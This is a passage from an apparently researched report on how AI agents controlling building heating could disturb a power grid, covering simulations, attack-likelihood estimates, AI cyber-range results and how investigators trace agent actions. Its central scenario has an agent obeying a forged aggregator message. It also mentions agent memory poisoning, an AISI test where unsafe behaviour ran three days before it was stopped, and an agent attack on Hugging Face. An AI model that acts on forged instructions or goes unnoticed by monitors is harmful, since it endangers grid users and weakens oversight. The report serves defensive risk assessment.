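Here u(a) is the operator's payoff from the action, given what the others are doing, and the sum covers every action b the operator can consider. T sets how strongly the operator favours the better actions. The operator is unlikely to choose a bad action, but it is always possible.

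The team gave some operators one of four advantages to represent AI:

- They could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only actions close to their current one.
- They got more turns.
- They suffered fewer network faults.
- They had a higher T, so they picked the best action more often.

Tapia and colleagues tested each advantage separately, with one to twelve AI-enabled operators of each kind, and ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 steps per run. They measured performance as the sum of the operators' payoffs minus the penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

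Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. Performance rose towards the best possible result with a few AI-enabled operators. It rose faster with more of them, but a growing number of runs then dropped to a much worse outcome. The team's reconstruction of the original model behaved similarly, and no run that reached the worse outcome recovered.

The paper attributes the drop to operators with AI, who had every option open and occasionally made a very bad choice. The next operator often couldn't compensate for it. Operators without AI made mistakes too, but their options were so narrow that the mistakes were small. They steadied the system, and the drop began when there were too few of them. RAND's popular article gives a different explanation, that operators without AI couldn't keep up.

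In a further test, the team restricted all the operators to actions close to their current ones. The runs became stable, but the shortfall from the best possible result was about 60 times as large as with one or three AI-enabled operators of each kind. The best results came when a few operators had a wide range of actions and many others had a narrow one. The team suggests limiting the range of actions open to AI or keeping a person involved in its decisions.

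The simulation contains no actual AI. In the original model, every operator could consider every action. The team relabelled that ability as AI and removed it from the non-AI operators, so the result is about large, uncoordinated changes, whoever makes them. The result also doesn't show that fast decisions are safe, because the team tested faster decisions, in the form of extra turns, only when every operator had a narrow choice of actions.

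The findings also call for caution because the team couldn't fully reproduce the original model's published results, the working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the simulated grid has no power lines that can overload. The simulation is better evidence for a principle than for a forecast. The facilities agent can move 60 MW in one step, the kind of freedom that caused trouble in the simulation, whereas a building manager who adjusts one office at a time can make only small mistakes.

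### Five mechanisms in the building case

Thapa and colleagues' review groups the ways AI changes the risk to infrastructure into five mechanisms. They screened 250 publications, kept 226, and coded each one under every mechanism it had evidence for. The middle column of this table applies the mechanisms to the constructed case:

| Mechanism | In the building case | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence: AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities | An employee can command three vendors' systems with one sentence | 157 |
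| Infiltration pathways: harm enters through data, models or suppliers | The agent acts on a forged message, or a team connects an agent that nobody approved | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation: a failure spreads through shared models, data or automated decisions | Agents from the same supplier raise demand at many companies, and the grid has to meet it | 23 |
| Control authority: people lose effective control of decisions | The manager approves 300 changes at once because the agent has been right for months | 40 |
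| Response capacity: the organisation can't detect, contain or recover in time | The company, the vendors and the agent's supplier each expect one of the others to stop it | 35 |

The review's example is an AI assistant in a grid operator's control room. Someone tampers with the documents it consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe action, and a tired operator accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. In the building case, by contrast, the manager who approves the command can't see the grid, and the control room staff who can see it don't know about the command.

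An AI agent can shorten the earlier part of the chain, between receiving a message and changing the settings at hundreds of sites. Power grids could already fail quickly without AI. Britain's 2019 power cut took only 80 seconds to develop. Thapa and colleagues are therefore less convincing about speed when they contrast AI failures, which may spread as fast as the software runs, with physical failures that take hours and leave operators time to respond.

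Their way of judging a response is more useful because it measures the time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone contains it, rather than the time a detector takes to raise an alert. AISI stopped its test within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the security alert that led to its discovery came on 19 July. A staff team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July hadn't learned of its significance. Both organisations specialise in AI, so a property company would probably take longer to notice, while the grid would have only seconds to respond.

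The number of sources shows how much researchers have written about each mechanism, not how often it causes harm. Cross-system propagation is the mechanism closest to the subject of this report, and it has the fewest sources. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence for it is sparse because such failures are hard to observe. Their literature search also ended in January 2026, six months before the incidents at OpenAI and AISI.

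Those two incidents took place on computer networks and did not affect a building or a power grid. The French refrigeration attack reached buildings, but there is no evidence that it used AI. The American data-centre losses came from fixed protective settings. None of these incidents is a public case of an AI agent harming a grid through buildings.

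## Judging how likely a deliberate chain is

No public record shows anyone using buildings to disturb a power grid, so an assessor can't estimate the likelihood by counting past cases. The assessor can instead break the likelihood into parts, judge each part, and check the result against past attacks on energy systems.

### Five parts of the estimate

A deliberate chain causes lasting harm only if all of these are true:

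1. Someone wants to do it, and the likely consequences don't put them off.
2. They gain access to enough controllable load.
3. They can coordinate it, so that the load moves together.
4. The grid's protection fails to absorb the change, and customers lose power.
5. The outage lasts.

The assessor has to choose the harm first, because the harm determines how much load is enough and whether the fifth part matters. After the failure of August 2019, British network companies reconnected every customer within about 45 minutes. A deliberate chain would need only the first four parts to produce the same result, but adding the fifth would turn it into a disaster.

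No single organisation holds the evidence for all five:

| Part | Evidence to look for | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Threats, attacks on similar companies, a current conflict | Government security agencies |
| Access | The megawatts that one account can command, and how many people hold such accounts | The control platform |
| Coordination | Whether one command reaches every site | The control platform and equipment suppliers |
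| Failure of protection | Reserve and inertia at the worst hour, compared with the possible change in demand | The grid operator |
| Duration | Time needed to reconnect customers, and stocks of spare equipment | Local network companies and the grid operator |

### When multiplication misleads

The rule for combining the parts is

P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

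where the vertical bar means "given". P(3 | 1, 2), for example, is the probability that someone who already has motive and access can also coordinate the load. It is easy to forget the conditions and guess each part by itself. If all five guesses are 10%, the product is 1 in 100,000, which looks reassuring and may be far too low.

Suppose the same login to a control platform provides both access and the ability to coordinate. Then P(3 | 1, 2) is close to 100%, and the estimated probability of the whole chain rises to about 1 in 10,000.

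Differences between attackers can distort the answer even more. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert with an 80% chance of getting through each of parts 2, 3 and 4, while the other nine have a 2% chance for each part. An attacker picked at random has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through all three parts, because the expert does so 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Multiplying the average chances for the three parts, which are 9.8% each, would give only about 1 in 1,000.

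Multiplying separate guesses about ability and motive can also give too high a figure. This happens if the countries most able to attack a grid have the least motive to do so because they have the most to lose from retaliation.

The estimate also depends on how many steps the analyst counts. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%, so an analyst can make almost any chain look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. This calculation also ignores that attackers who fail at one step may find a way round it or try again later.

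A Bayesian network deals with dependence better. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses one to estimate the risk from a given AI model, and criticises AI companies' danger thresholds because they rarely rest on a specific threat. In the building case, arrows could run from the type of attacker to motive, access and coordination, and from a shared platform to access and coordination. Someone still has to guess the probabilities, but a reader can see which guess most affects the answer and try a different one.

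### GovAI's analysis of a $100 billion attack

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, starts with a loss of $100 billion and examines what an attacker would have to do to cause it.

GovAI estimates that a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough calculation supports this. Such a blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours without power, and a ten-thousandth of that is about 1.7 million. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off up to 225,000 customers, who would reach that total in seven and a half hours if each were one person. The outage lasted only a few hours, but one customer is often a whole household, so the actual total could be close to 1.7 million.

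GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascading failure and then keeping the power off. It found no single technical bottleneck in either, so AI could not make the attack possible by supplying just one piece of expertise. The main obstacle is organisational, because the attacker would have to coordinate many different capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets.

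For low-skilled groups, that obstacle is the coordination part of the estimate. GovAI argues that an AI system capable of enabling such a group to carry out a $100 billion attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. For the most capable states, the limiting part is motive. They may already have the capacity, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them outside an active conflict. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

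GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it, though it is still useful for thinking about smaller attacks on infrastructure. GovAI suggests that $10 billion attacks, which look qualitatively easier, may make better thresholds.

A $10 billion attack would still be enormous. At the same cost per person per day, about $143, it would leave 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million, close to the population of Britain, for a day. A one-day blackout might have to affect even more people to reach $10 billion, because a short outage probably costs less per day than a long one while food and back-up fuel last.

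Attackers have caused losses of this size outside the power grid. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts the damage from NotPetya, a malicious program that halted the shipping company Maersk for a week, at more than $10 billion. NotPetya spread from computer to computer by itself, so its makers didn't have to attack each victim separately. But an assessor can't enter "qualitatively easier" in the formula as a probability, because it is only a comparison.

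### Whether a shared platform removes the obstacle

Coordinating an attack on many targets is hard when each one must be attacked separately. But when thousands of buildings share one control platform, whoever controls the platform can command them all. A shared platform could therefore weaken the constraint that GovAI identified. This is an inference from how the platforms work, not one of GovAI's conclusions.

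Electricity generation and storage are spreading over more sites, while control of those sites is becoming more concentrated. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, argues that spreading generation and batteries over many sites greatly increases the number of targets an adversary would have to disrupt to cause a blackout. It also observes that aggregators are bringing those sites under common control. Help Net Security reports that a fairly small number of trading firms and manufacturers' platforms control large batteries, and that several of them direct hundreds of megawatts at sites with different owners.

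Events in 2026 suggest that attackers can now reach many sites without great difficulty when the sites are alike. The French supermarket attack hit about 700 sites through similar controllers. Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) reports at least 30 incidents at local water systems in the United States on 26 and 27 July. Federal officials had not formally blamed anyone by mid-August, so it isn't certain that one group caused them all.

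But those attackers could repeat one method at poorly protected sites, whereas GovAI's scenario requires many methods. Controlling a platform would give the attacker only access and coordination. The attacker would still have to move more load than the grid's reserve can absorb, then stop engineers from restoring the supply after someone cut off the platform. A shared platform therefore makes a short outage more likely but has little effect on the likelihood of a week-long one.

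An assessor can measure difficulty by the number of separately controlled systems an attacker would have to compromise, rather than the number of buildings. Compromising one shared platform may be enough to reach ten thousand buildings, which could require ten thousand separate attacks if each building were controlled separately.

### More alarming estimates

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an attack through buildings sound much simpler. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI. They write that hacked thermostats could repeatedly switch equipment on and off, causing power surges that burn out transformers, some of which take years to replace. They also expect AI to give rogue groups abilities that only states and highly skilled operatives have today.

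If Hendrycks and colleagues were right about the transformers, thermostats alone could cause a lasting outage, without the organisation that GovAI describes. But they cite no study for the claim, don't estimate how many thermostats it would take, and don't account for protective equipment. Published simulations of sudden load changes mostly end in overloaded lines, tripped generators or disconnected customers. Too much heating at once could overload a neighbourhood transformer, but that would cut off only a small area, and the transformers that take longest to replace are usually much larger. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested.

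*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a scenario in which power, banking, phones and flights all fail together in the United States in 2030. It calls this "unnervingly plausible" but gives no probability. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that he expects a major attack to hit one sector, such as utilities or health care, rather than everything at once. An attack on one sector requires less coordination, so it is easier to believe.

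Centrii puts the probability of at least one major attack on grid batteries by 2031 at 92.1%, defining "major" as affecting a million or more people. According to Help Net Security, the figure drops to 61.4% if operators have to certify their systems to a security standard and rehearse the scenario every quarter.

The numbers come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program repeats a calculation with randomly varied inputs and counts how often a given result occurs. Centrii ran the simulation 10,000 times, using assumed rates of attacker break-ins. Centrii also assumed that attackers' abilities would improve by 15% a year and that the amount of storage would grow by 25 to 35% a year. The resulting probability rises and falls with the assumed break-in rates, so the simulation can't show that those rates were right.

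The decimal place in 92.1% is also misleading. With 10,000 runs, random variation is only about 0.3 percentage points, however poor the assumptions are. The figure is precise only as a calculation of what Centrii's inputs imply.

The forecast amounts to a 40% chance every year if spread evenly over five years. At that rate, the chance of a decade without such an attack would be less than 1 in 100, yet nothing like it has happened. No past event supports the forecast, but the absence of attacks doesn't refute it, because battery fleets used to be much smaller.

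Centrii also has a commercial interest, because security firms gain when battery owners are worried, and such firms sell help with certification and drills. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the assumed break-in rates before using it. Centrii's cost estimate is less extreme than its probability estimate. It expects a national blackout in Britain to cost £2 billion to £10 billion, which is closer to GovAI's $10 billion case than to its $100 billion one.

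### What attackers have done so far

| Attack | What it reached | Effect on electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Regional electricity companies | Up to 225,000 customers without power for a few hours |
| Poland, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant | No customers lost power |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small power plant | The plant was offline for four days, with no effect on national supply |
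| United States, August 2026 warning | Industrial controllers in several sectors, including energy | No outage reported |

Herttuainen and colleagues note that the Ukrainian case was the first documented attack on industrial control equipment to cause a large blackout. More than a decade later, it is still the benchmark for scale.

The Polish attack had more targets but less effect. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, found that the wind and solar farms lost contact with the local network company but kept generating. The heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, kept supplying heat. The parts of the estimate can therefore differ widely. The attackers had motive, access to dozens of sites and enough coordination to strike on the same day, but the attack didn't cut off anyone's power.

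The evidence for the British case comes from press reports. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*, which relays a story from The Telegraph, quotes a government source who called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". The source added that the site was far below the size at which a generator must legally report an attack, so other attacks on small sites may be missing from the record.

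In the American case, intruders are using AI to write attack scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. The agencies say this dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed. They judge that the intruders are probably exploring systems and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory doesn't give the number of sites affected, so it is stronger evidence about the intruders' intentions and methods than about how likely they are to succeed.

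No report says AI played a part in the Ukrainian or British outage. For cyberattacks in general, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but considers it uncertain whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe, because cause and effect are hard to separate.

The record so far is a reason not to treat a very large grid attack as routine or close at hand, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could carry one out. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. But he also thought it likely that hackers were already inside the office networks of critical infrastructure companies, waiting for a time of their choosing. If so, the lack of large attacks partly reflects restraint,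 and a war could suddenly give attackers who already have some of the access they need a reason to act.

### AI models on simulated industrial networks

A cyber range is a practice network built for people or AI models to attack safely. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called Cooling Tower, where the task is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model couldn't finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both models got stuck in the ordinary IT systems they had to get through before reaching the control equipment, so their failures are little evidence of how well they could attack the equipment itself.

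The AI Security Institute reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete the range. Because there were only ten attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The same version completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts.

The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. They are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how the models would perform against defended company systems. Cooling Tower also represents only one industrial system, whereas GovAI's scenario has dozens to hundreds of targets. Cooling Tower doesn't include a power grid with reserve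 and load shedding, or engineers trying to restore the supply.

OpenAI made a stronger claim in September 2026, saying that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This claim directly concerns defended systems, but it is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, not a result from an industrial range.

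These abilities also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found in July that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks performed about as well on the institute's longer ranges as a leading closed model from seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match the May result on Cooling Tower around the end of 2026. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop misuse by suspending accounts, as it could with an online service.

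An assessor can use these results to raise the estimated probability of access, particularly where a control platform is poorly protected and an intruder already has a foothold. The results may also justify a smaller increase for coordination, since one person could run many copies of a model. They give no reason to change the estimates of whether the grid's protection would fail or how long an outage would last.

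## Following a chain through separate records

One winter afternoon, the property company's facilities agent reads a message sent in its aggregator's name. The message warns of a power shortage that evening and asks customers to heat their buildings early. The agent tells all 300 offices to heat at full power for an hour from 14:10. If the equipment was idle before, each office draws an extra 200 kW, for a total of 60 MW. Twenty-one other similar companies use the same agent service and receive the same message, so 6,600 offices add 1,320 MW of demand that nobody had forecast.

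An investigator who wants to know what happened, and whether the message was genuine, has to work from the traces that each command left. For one command to one office, they might look like this:

| Record | Owner | Time resolution | Identifier | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tool-call log | Property company, with a separate log at the agent's supplier | Milliseconds | Task number and call number | 30 to 90 days |
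| Control platform's command log | Optimiser vendor | One second | Customer account, site and command number | One year |
| Building controller's history | Building owner or maintenance contractor | Readings every 5 to 15 minutes | Name of the equipment or setting | A few weeks, until new entries overwrite it |
| Electricity meter | Metering company or electricity supplier | 30 minutes | Meter number | One year or more |
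| Grid frequency measurements | Grid operator | One second or finer | None, only a time and a place | Several years |

The resolutions and retention periods in this example are assumed. The actual values depend on the equipment and the contracts, so an assessor should ask each owner for them.

Records can be hard to combine even inside one company. POWER magazine reports that many utilities monitor their office networks, control systems and cloud services separately. It also cites a finding by the security firm Palo Alto Networks that in 75% of breaches, the logs contained signs that should have revealed the problem, but those signs were scattered across different tools. The firm sells software that combines logs, so the exact figure warrants some caution.

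### Where the trail breaks

The same command has different numbers in the agent's log and the vendor's log. The two logs share only the site and the property company's account. If staff and other software also use that account, the vendor can't tell whether the agent, a staff member or another program sent the command.

The agent's record is split between two companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company hosting a language model can log the model's inputs and outputs but can't observe what the agent then does with its tools. The aggregator's message would therefore appear in the supplier's log, and the resulting commands in the property company's.

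At the building, the command becomes a new temperature setting on a particular piece of equipment, and the command number is usually lost. The investigator can try to match the setting to the command by time, but the clocks on different systems differ. Suppose the platform sends the command at 14:06 and the controller's clock is ten minutes slow. The controller records the new setting at 13:56, so the change appears to come before the command. Software that considers only commands with earlier timestamps will reject the correct one and may pick an unrelated command instead.

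The meter records one half-hourly total for heating, lifts, lights and computers. Heating at 200 kW from 14:10 adds 67 kWh to the reading for 14:00 to 14:30, the same as heating at 133 kW for the whole half-hour.

Half-hourly averaging hides how quickly demand rose, which the grid operator needs to know. If all 6,600 offices start at 14:10, demand jumps by as much as Britain's secured loss, and their meters record an extra 440 MWh in the half-hour from 14:00. If they start evenly between 14:00 and 14:20, demand rises by about 1 MW a second, but the meters record the same total.

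Finer metering would help with this but would take a lot of storage. A meter that takes a reading every second produces 86,400 a day instead of 48. In homes, such readings would also reveal when people wake up, cook and go out. They still wouldn't identify who had asked for the heating, because electricity carries no record of that.

Grid frequency responds to the balance of all supply and demand, so one property company's 60 MW cannot be distinguished from ordinary fluctuations. The combined 1,320 MW is easy to see, but a power station failure would produce the same measurement.

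In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where agents from different organisations interact and nobody can link the records afterwards. They recommend a shared way of identifying agents and a trusted log made up of sections that each organisation signs. These measures could link the agent's log to the platform's and perhaps to the controller's. They can't link the meter and frequency measurements, because the information needed to link them never existed.

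### How a provenance graph works

Computer security has a well-developed method for tracing causes within one machine. A provenance record shows which action, data or instruction led to which later action, and a provenance graph joins many of these records. *SoK: History is a Vast Early Warning System* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how investigators build such a graph from an operating system's logs. Each program, file or network connection is a point, and each event, such as a program reading a file, is an arrow. Investigators follow the arrows backwards to find the origin of an attack and forwards to find what else it affected.

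Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, give a small example:

1. A user receives an email with a malicious link and clicks on it.
2. The email program passes the link to the web browser.
3. The browser saves a file.
4. The file runs as a program that gives an outsider access to the computer.

An administrator notices the strange program and traces it back to the file and then to the browser, but can't trace it any further. In 29 minutes the user had visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, and the graph contains 225 network connections, any of which could have delivered the file.

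Dependency explosion occurs when a long-running program reads many inputs and produces many outputs, and the log doesn't show which input led to which output. To be safe, the investigator has to assume that each output depends on everything the program had read by then.

The cause is the rule that most tracing software uses. *SPARSE* (2024), a paper on investigating attacks in real time, states it formally. An event that goes from point u₁ to point v₁ at time t₁ is a possible cause of another that goes from u₂ to v₂ at time t₂ if

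v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂

In the example, a web page reaches the browser (v₁), and the browser later saves a file (u₂). Every page that loaded before the save meets both conditions. Choosing the page nearest in time doesn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues found that the connection closest in time to the save was to Google, and that 21 harmless connections were active between when the browser visited the malicious page and when it saved the file.

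They solved this by dividing the browser's activity into units. Long-running programs usually work in a loop that handles one request on each pass, and all 94 they examined did. They modified programs to log the start of each pass and any data handed from one pass to another. In the example, this cut the graph from 354 arrows to 23 and kept the malicious email. The extra records made the logs about 12% larger on average.

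### The same problem in an AI agent

The facilities agent is also a long-running program. If it reads 400 messages before it sends the 300 commands, there are 120,000 possible links between a message and a command, although one message may have led to all 300 commands. The property company can rule out many of these links by giving every request its own task number and logging what the agent reads during each task.

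Keeping tasks separate does not fully protect an agent that has a memory. The agent might save a note from a forged message on Monday and act on it on Thursday, during a task in which it never opened the message. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an auditing program, NeuroTaint, that follows content from its source through tool calls and stored notes to a later action. Its developers knew of no test for this, so they evaluated it mainly on one they had built.

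Other researchers have tried to recover the links from ordinary logs. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs a graph from a time-ordered list of tool calls. However, there are no correct answers to check such graphs against, and its developers haven't assessed it on very long logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that covers the complete chain.

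Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it, which matters when an investigator has to assign blame. A forged message can cause the agent to heat 300 offices even though it doesn't justify doing so. In another case, the agent may have read the message but acted because the price was low. A log of inputs shows only that the message was available to the agent, not whether it affected its decision.

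Dependency explosion can also spread between machines. *HADES* (2024), a paper on attacks on company networks, notes that this happens when investigators link computers merely because they were connected. A control platform is connected to thousands of buildings, so such a graph would link every customer to every office. *HADES* instead divides the activity by login session. The property company could benefit similarly by giving the agent and each employee separate accounts.

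### Searching backwards from the harm

An investigator with poor records might think of testing every possible sequence of actions. If the connected systems allow 200 different actions, and any of them can occur at each of five steps, the number of ordered sequences is

200⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹¹

or 320 billion. A simulation that took one second for each would need about 10,000 years.

Working backwards makes the task manageable. Suppose only 4 of the 200 actions could have directly caused the harm, and each earlier step also has only four possible causes. Over five steps, that leaves 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences. If a good record at every step shows which of the four causes occurred, the investigator has to check only 20 possibilities, four at each step. Each missing record multiplies the number of possible sequences by four.

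In the building case, the search starts with the frequency measurements. If the 50 Hz grid has 120 GW·s of stored energy and frequency initially fell by 0.275 Hz per second, the imbalance was

2 × 120 × 0.275 / 50 = 1.32 GW

This is approximate, because operators estimate the stored energy and some reserve responds within the first second. But it rules out any single office, and any single company with 60 MW. Once the grid operator has checked that no power station or cable failed, the investigator can skip the meters and ask the companies that run control platforms how many megawatts of load they commanded to start at 14:10. The investigator can then trace those starts to the agents' commands, and the commands to the message. Whether the result was an attack or an ordinary response to a request is a separate judgement.

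Backward searches can still produce graphs too large for people to use. In one of *SPARSE*'s test cases, tracing back from a suspicious event gave a graph of about 200,000 arrows, which the software reduced to about 27. Technical managers surveyed about security products wanted graphs of 10 to 100 arrows, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025).

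Missing records are harder to deal with than surplus ones. *SherAgent* (2026) observes that methods which follow connections through a graph stall when a point or an arrow is missing. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar warn that even graphs built from one computer's system logs can be incomplete or wrong, because the logging software misses events or the analysis links the wrong ones. Graphs built from the records of dozens of companies are likely to have more gaps and errors.

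### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier would show the vendor which agent sent a command, whereas the vendor's log now shows only the account. The basic standards already exist, and *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of what agents do, lists two from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). One, from 2022, covers decentralised identifiers, which an owner can create without a central registry. The other, from May 2025, covers digital credentials that a recipient can verify.

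Their use for agents is at an earlier stage. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique identifier of this kind, because other attributes only narrow down the group it belongs to. Thousands of agents could share the same model name and version, for instance. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that it was too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

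It isn't obvious what should count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, imagines an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself, one of which approves a decision. The paper argues that the law must at least connect an AI's actions to the people best able to control it, and calls this connection "thin" identity. In the property company's case, one identifier for the whole deployment would be enough to find the responsible firm, but the investigator would need a separate identifier for each copy to find the right log entry.

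The main drawback is reduced privacy. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, its suppliers can pool their records and learn how the company runs its buildings. Using a different identifier with each supplier prevents this, but then somebody has to keep a list that connects the identifiers.

### Trace identifiers

A trace identifier belongs to a request rather than an agent. The first program creates a random number and sends it with the request. Every later program writes that number in its own log and passes it on, so searching for the number finds the entire sequence. Software companies already use this method to find faults. The W3C's standard format, Trace Context, dates from 2020, and *NovaFabric* lists the format's second version as still a draft in July 2026.

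This would repair the link between the agent's log and the platform's and lessen the clock problem, because the investigator could match entries by number instead of time. The number might also reach the building controller if the equipment has room for it. Otherwise, the device that connects the building to the platform would have to record which command changed which setting. In either case, the investigator could still follow the chain only as far as the meter.

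The number takes up almost no space, but useful logs must also store the details that go with it. Companies that use tracing to find slow requests often save only a sample of them, which may not include the harmful command. A trace also reveals a company's suppliers and the order in which it uses them. A vendor that wants to keep this secret can replace the number when a request enters its system, and the trail then breaks at the same boundary as before. Reid and colleagues add that the big software vendors may adopt incompatible standards, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

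Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account behind it without giving the agent a permanent identifier. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase or reference code where the agent will read it, then asks the model's supplier to search for it in logs from a narrow window of time. The supplier returns the matching accounts and doesn't disclose anyone else's conversations. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to avoid it, though the tests only simulated the supplier's log searches.

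The building case may not need a planted code. If the aggregator's message had a reference number, the agent service's model supplier could search its logs from 14:00 to 14:10 for that number and find all 22 accounts. The method doesn't work if the language model runs on computers that the agent's operator controls, because no outside supplier has a log to search. Automatic summaries may also drop the number before the model reads it. Because the method lets an outside body have customers' conversations searched, Chocron and colleagues want suppliers to accept only authorised requests, limit how many they process and keep a record of each.

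### Shared incident reports

Two organisations can each hold part of the explanation for an incident without knowing it. This happened in the Hugging Face incident, which Hugging Face and OpenAI at first investigated separately. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack's traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

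Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents share an environment agree in advance to report incidents to one another. But in the building case, the 22 companies have nothing to report, because their offices were warm, their bills were normal and every command was valid. The grid operator would first have to announce the time and size of the disturbance and ask platforms and agent suppliers to check their logs. In this example, no reporting agreement covers all of these companies.

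An early announcement would also keep evidence from being lost. NERC published its review of the July 2024 data-centre disconnections about six months after the event. Under the retention periods in the table, the controller's history and the agent's log would both be gone by then unless somebody had saved them.

Keeping everything for longer may not take much more storage. In tests on computer security logs, Inam and colleagues made the logs up to 185 times smaller by filtering out redundant events and compressing the rest. At that rate, six months of logs would fit in the space normally needed for one day's. However, heavier filtering tended to make unusual activity harder to detect, and the tests didn't cover building controllers. Companies may worry more about secrecy than storage, since a report can reveal a security failure to customers and competitors.

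### Comparing records without disclosing them

Organizations can compare some records without handing over their logs. Cryptographic methods can find the entries that two lists have in common while keeping the rest private. A vendor and an agent supplier could use such a method to match trace identifiers, but only if both had recorded the same identifiers.

A related method adds up secret numbers. Suppose three platforms started 400, 500 and 420 MW at 14:10 and don't want to reveal their figures. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

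| Platform | True figure (MW) | Random adjustments | Figure sent to the grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | +300 and +400 | 1,100 |
| B | 500 | −300 and +100 | 300 |
| C | 420 | −400 and −100 | −80 |
| Total | 1,320 | 0 | 1,320 |

The adjustments cancel out, so the grid operator learns only the platforms' total. This would partly make up for the missing identifier in the frequency measurements, because the operator could compare that total with the size of the disturbance. If the two matched, the operator would have good reason to ask for the detailed logs.

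The mathematics is well established, but using it to compare building platforms with grid measurements is still only an idea. If only two platforms took part, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from a published total. The method also would not detect a false figure submitted by a platform. Signed logs would help an investigator check the figure later, but Reid and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that a company vouched for an entry, not that the action took place.

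## Telling a harmful chain from ordinary operation

Every check in the building example can pass on the day the grid is disturbed. Suppose each optimiser may raise its building's demand by up to 50 kW without asking anyone. Ten thousand optimisers can all obey that rule and add 500 MW between them. If xᵢ is the increase in building i and N is the number of buildings:

each building's check: xᵢ ≤ 50 kW

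all that follows for the grid: x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≤ N × 50 kW

The check in each building tests whether 50 kW is allowed, but doesn't account for how many buildings are involved. With 10,000 buildings the total is at most 500 MW, which Britain's grid should absorb on an ordinary day. With 30,000 it could reach 1,500 MW, which is more than the secured loss of 1,320 MW. Nothing inside a building distinguishes the two cases. More careful checking doesn't help, because even a perfect check would only confirm for each building that 50 kW is allowed.

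### Secure parts, insecure whole

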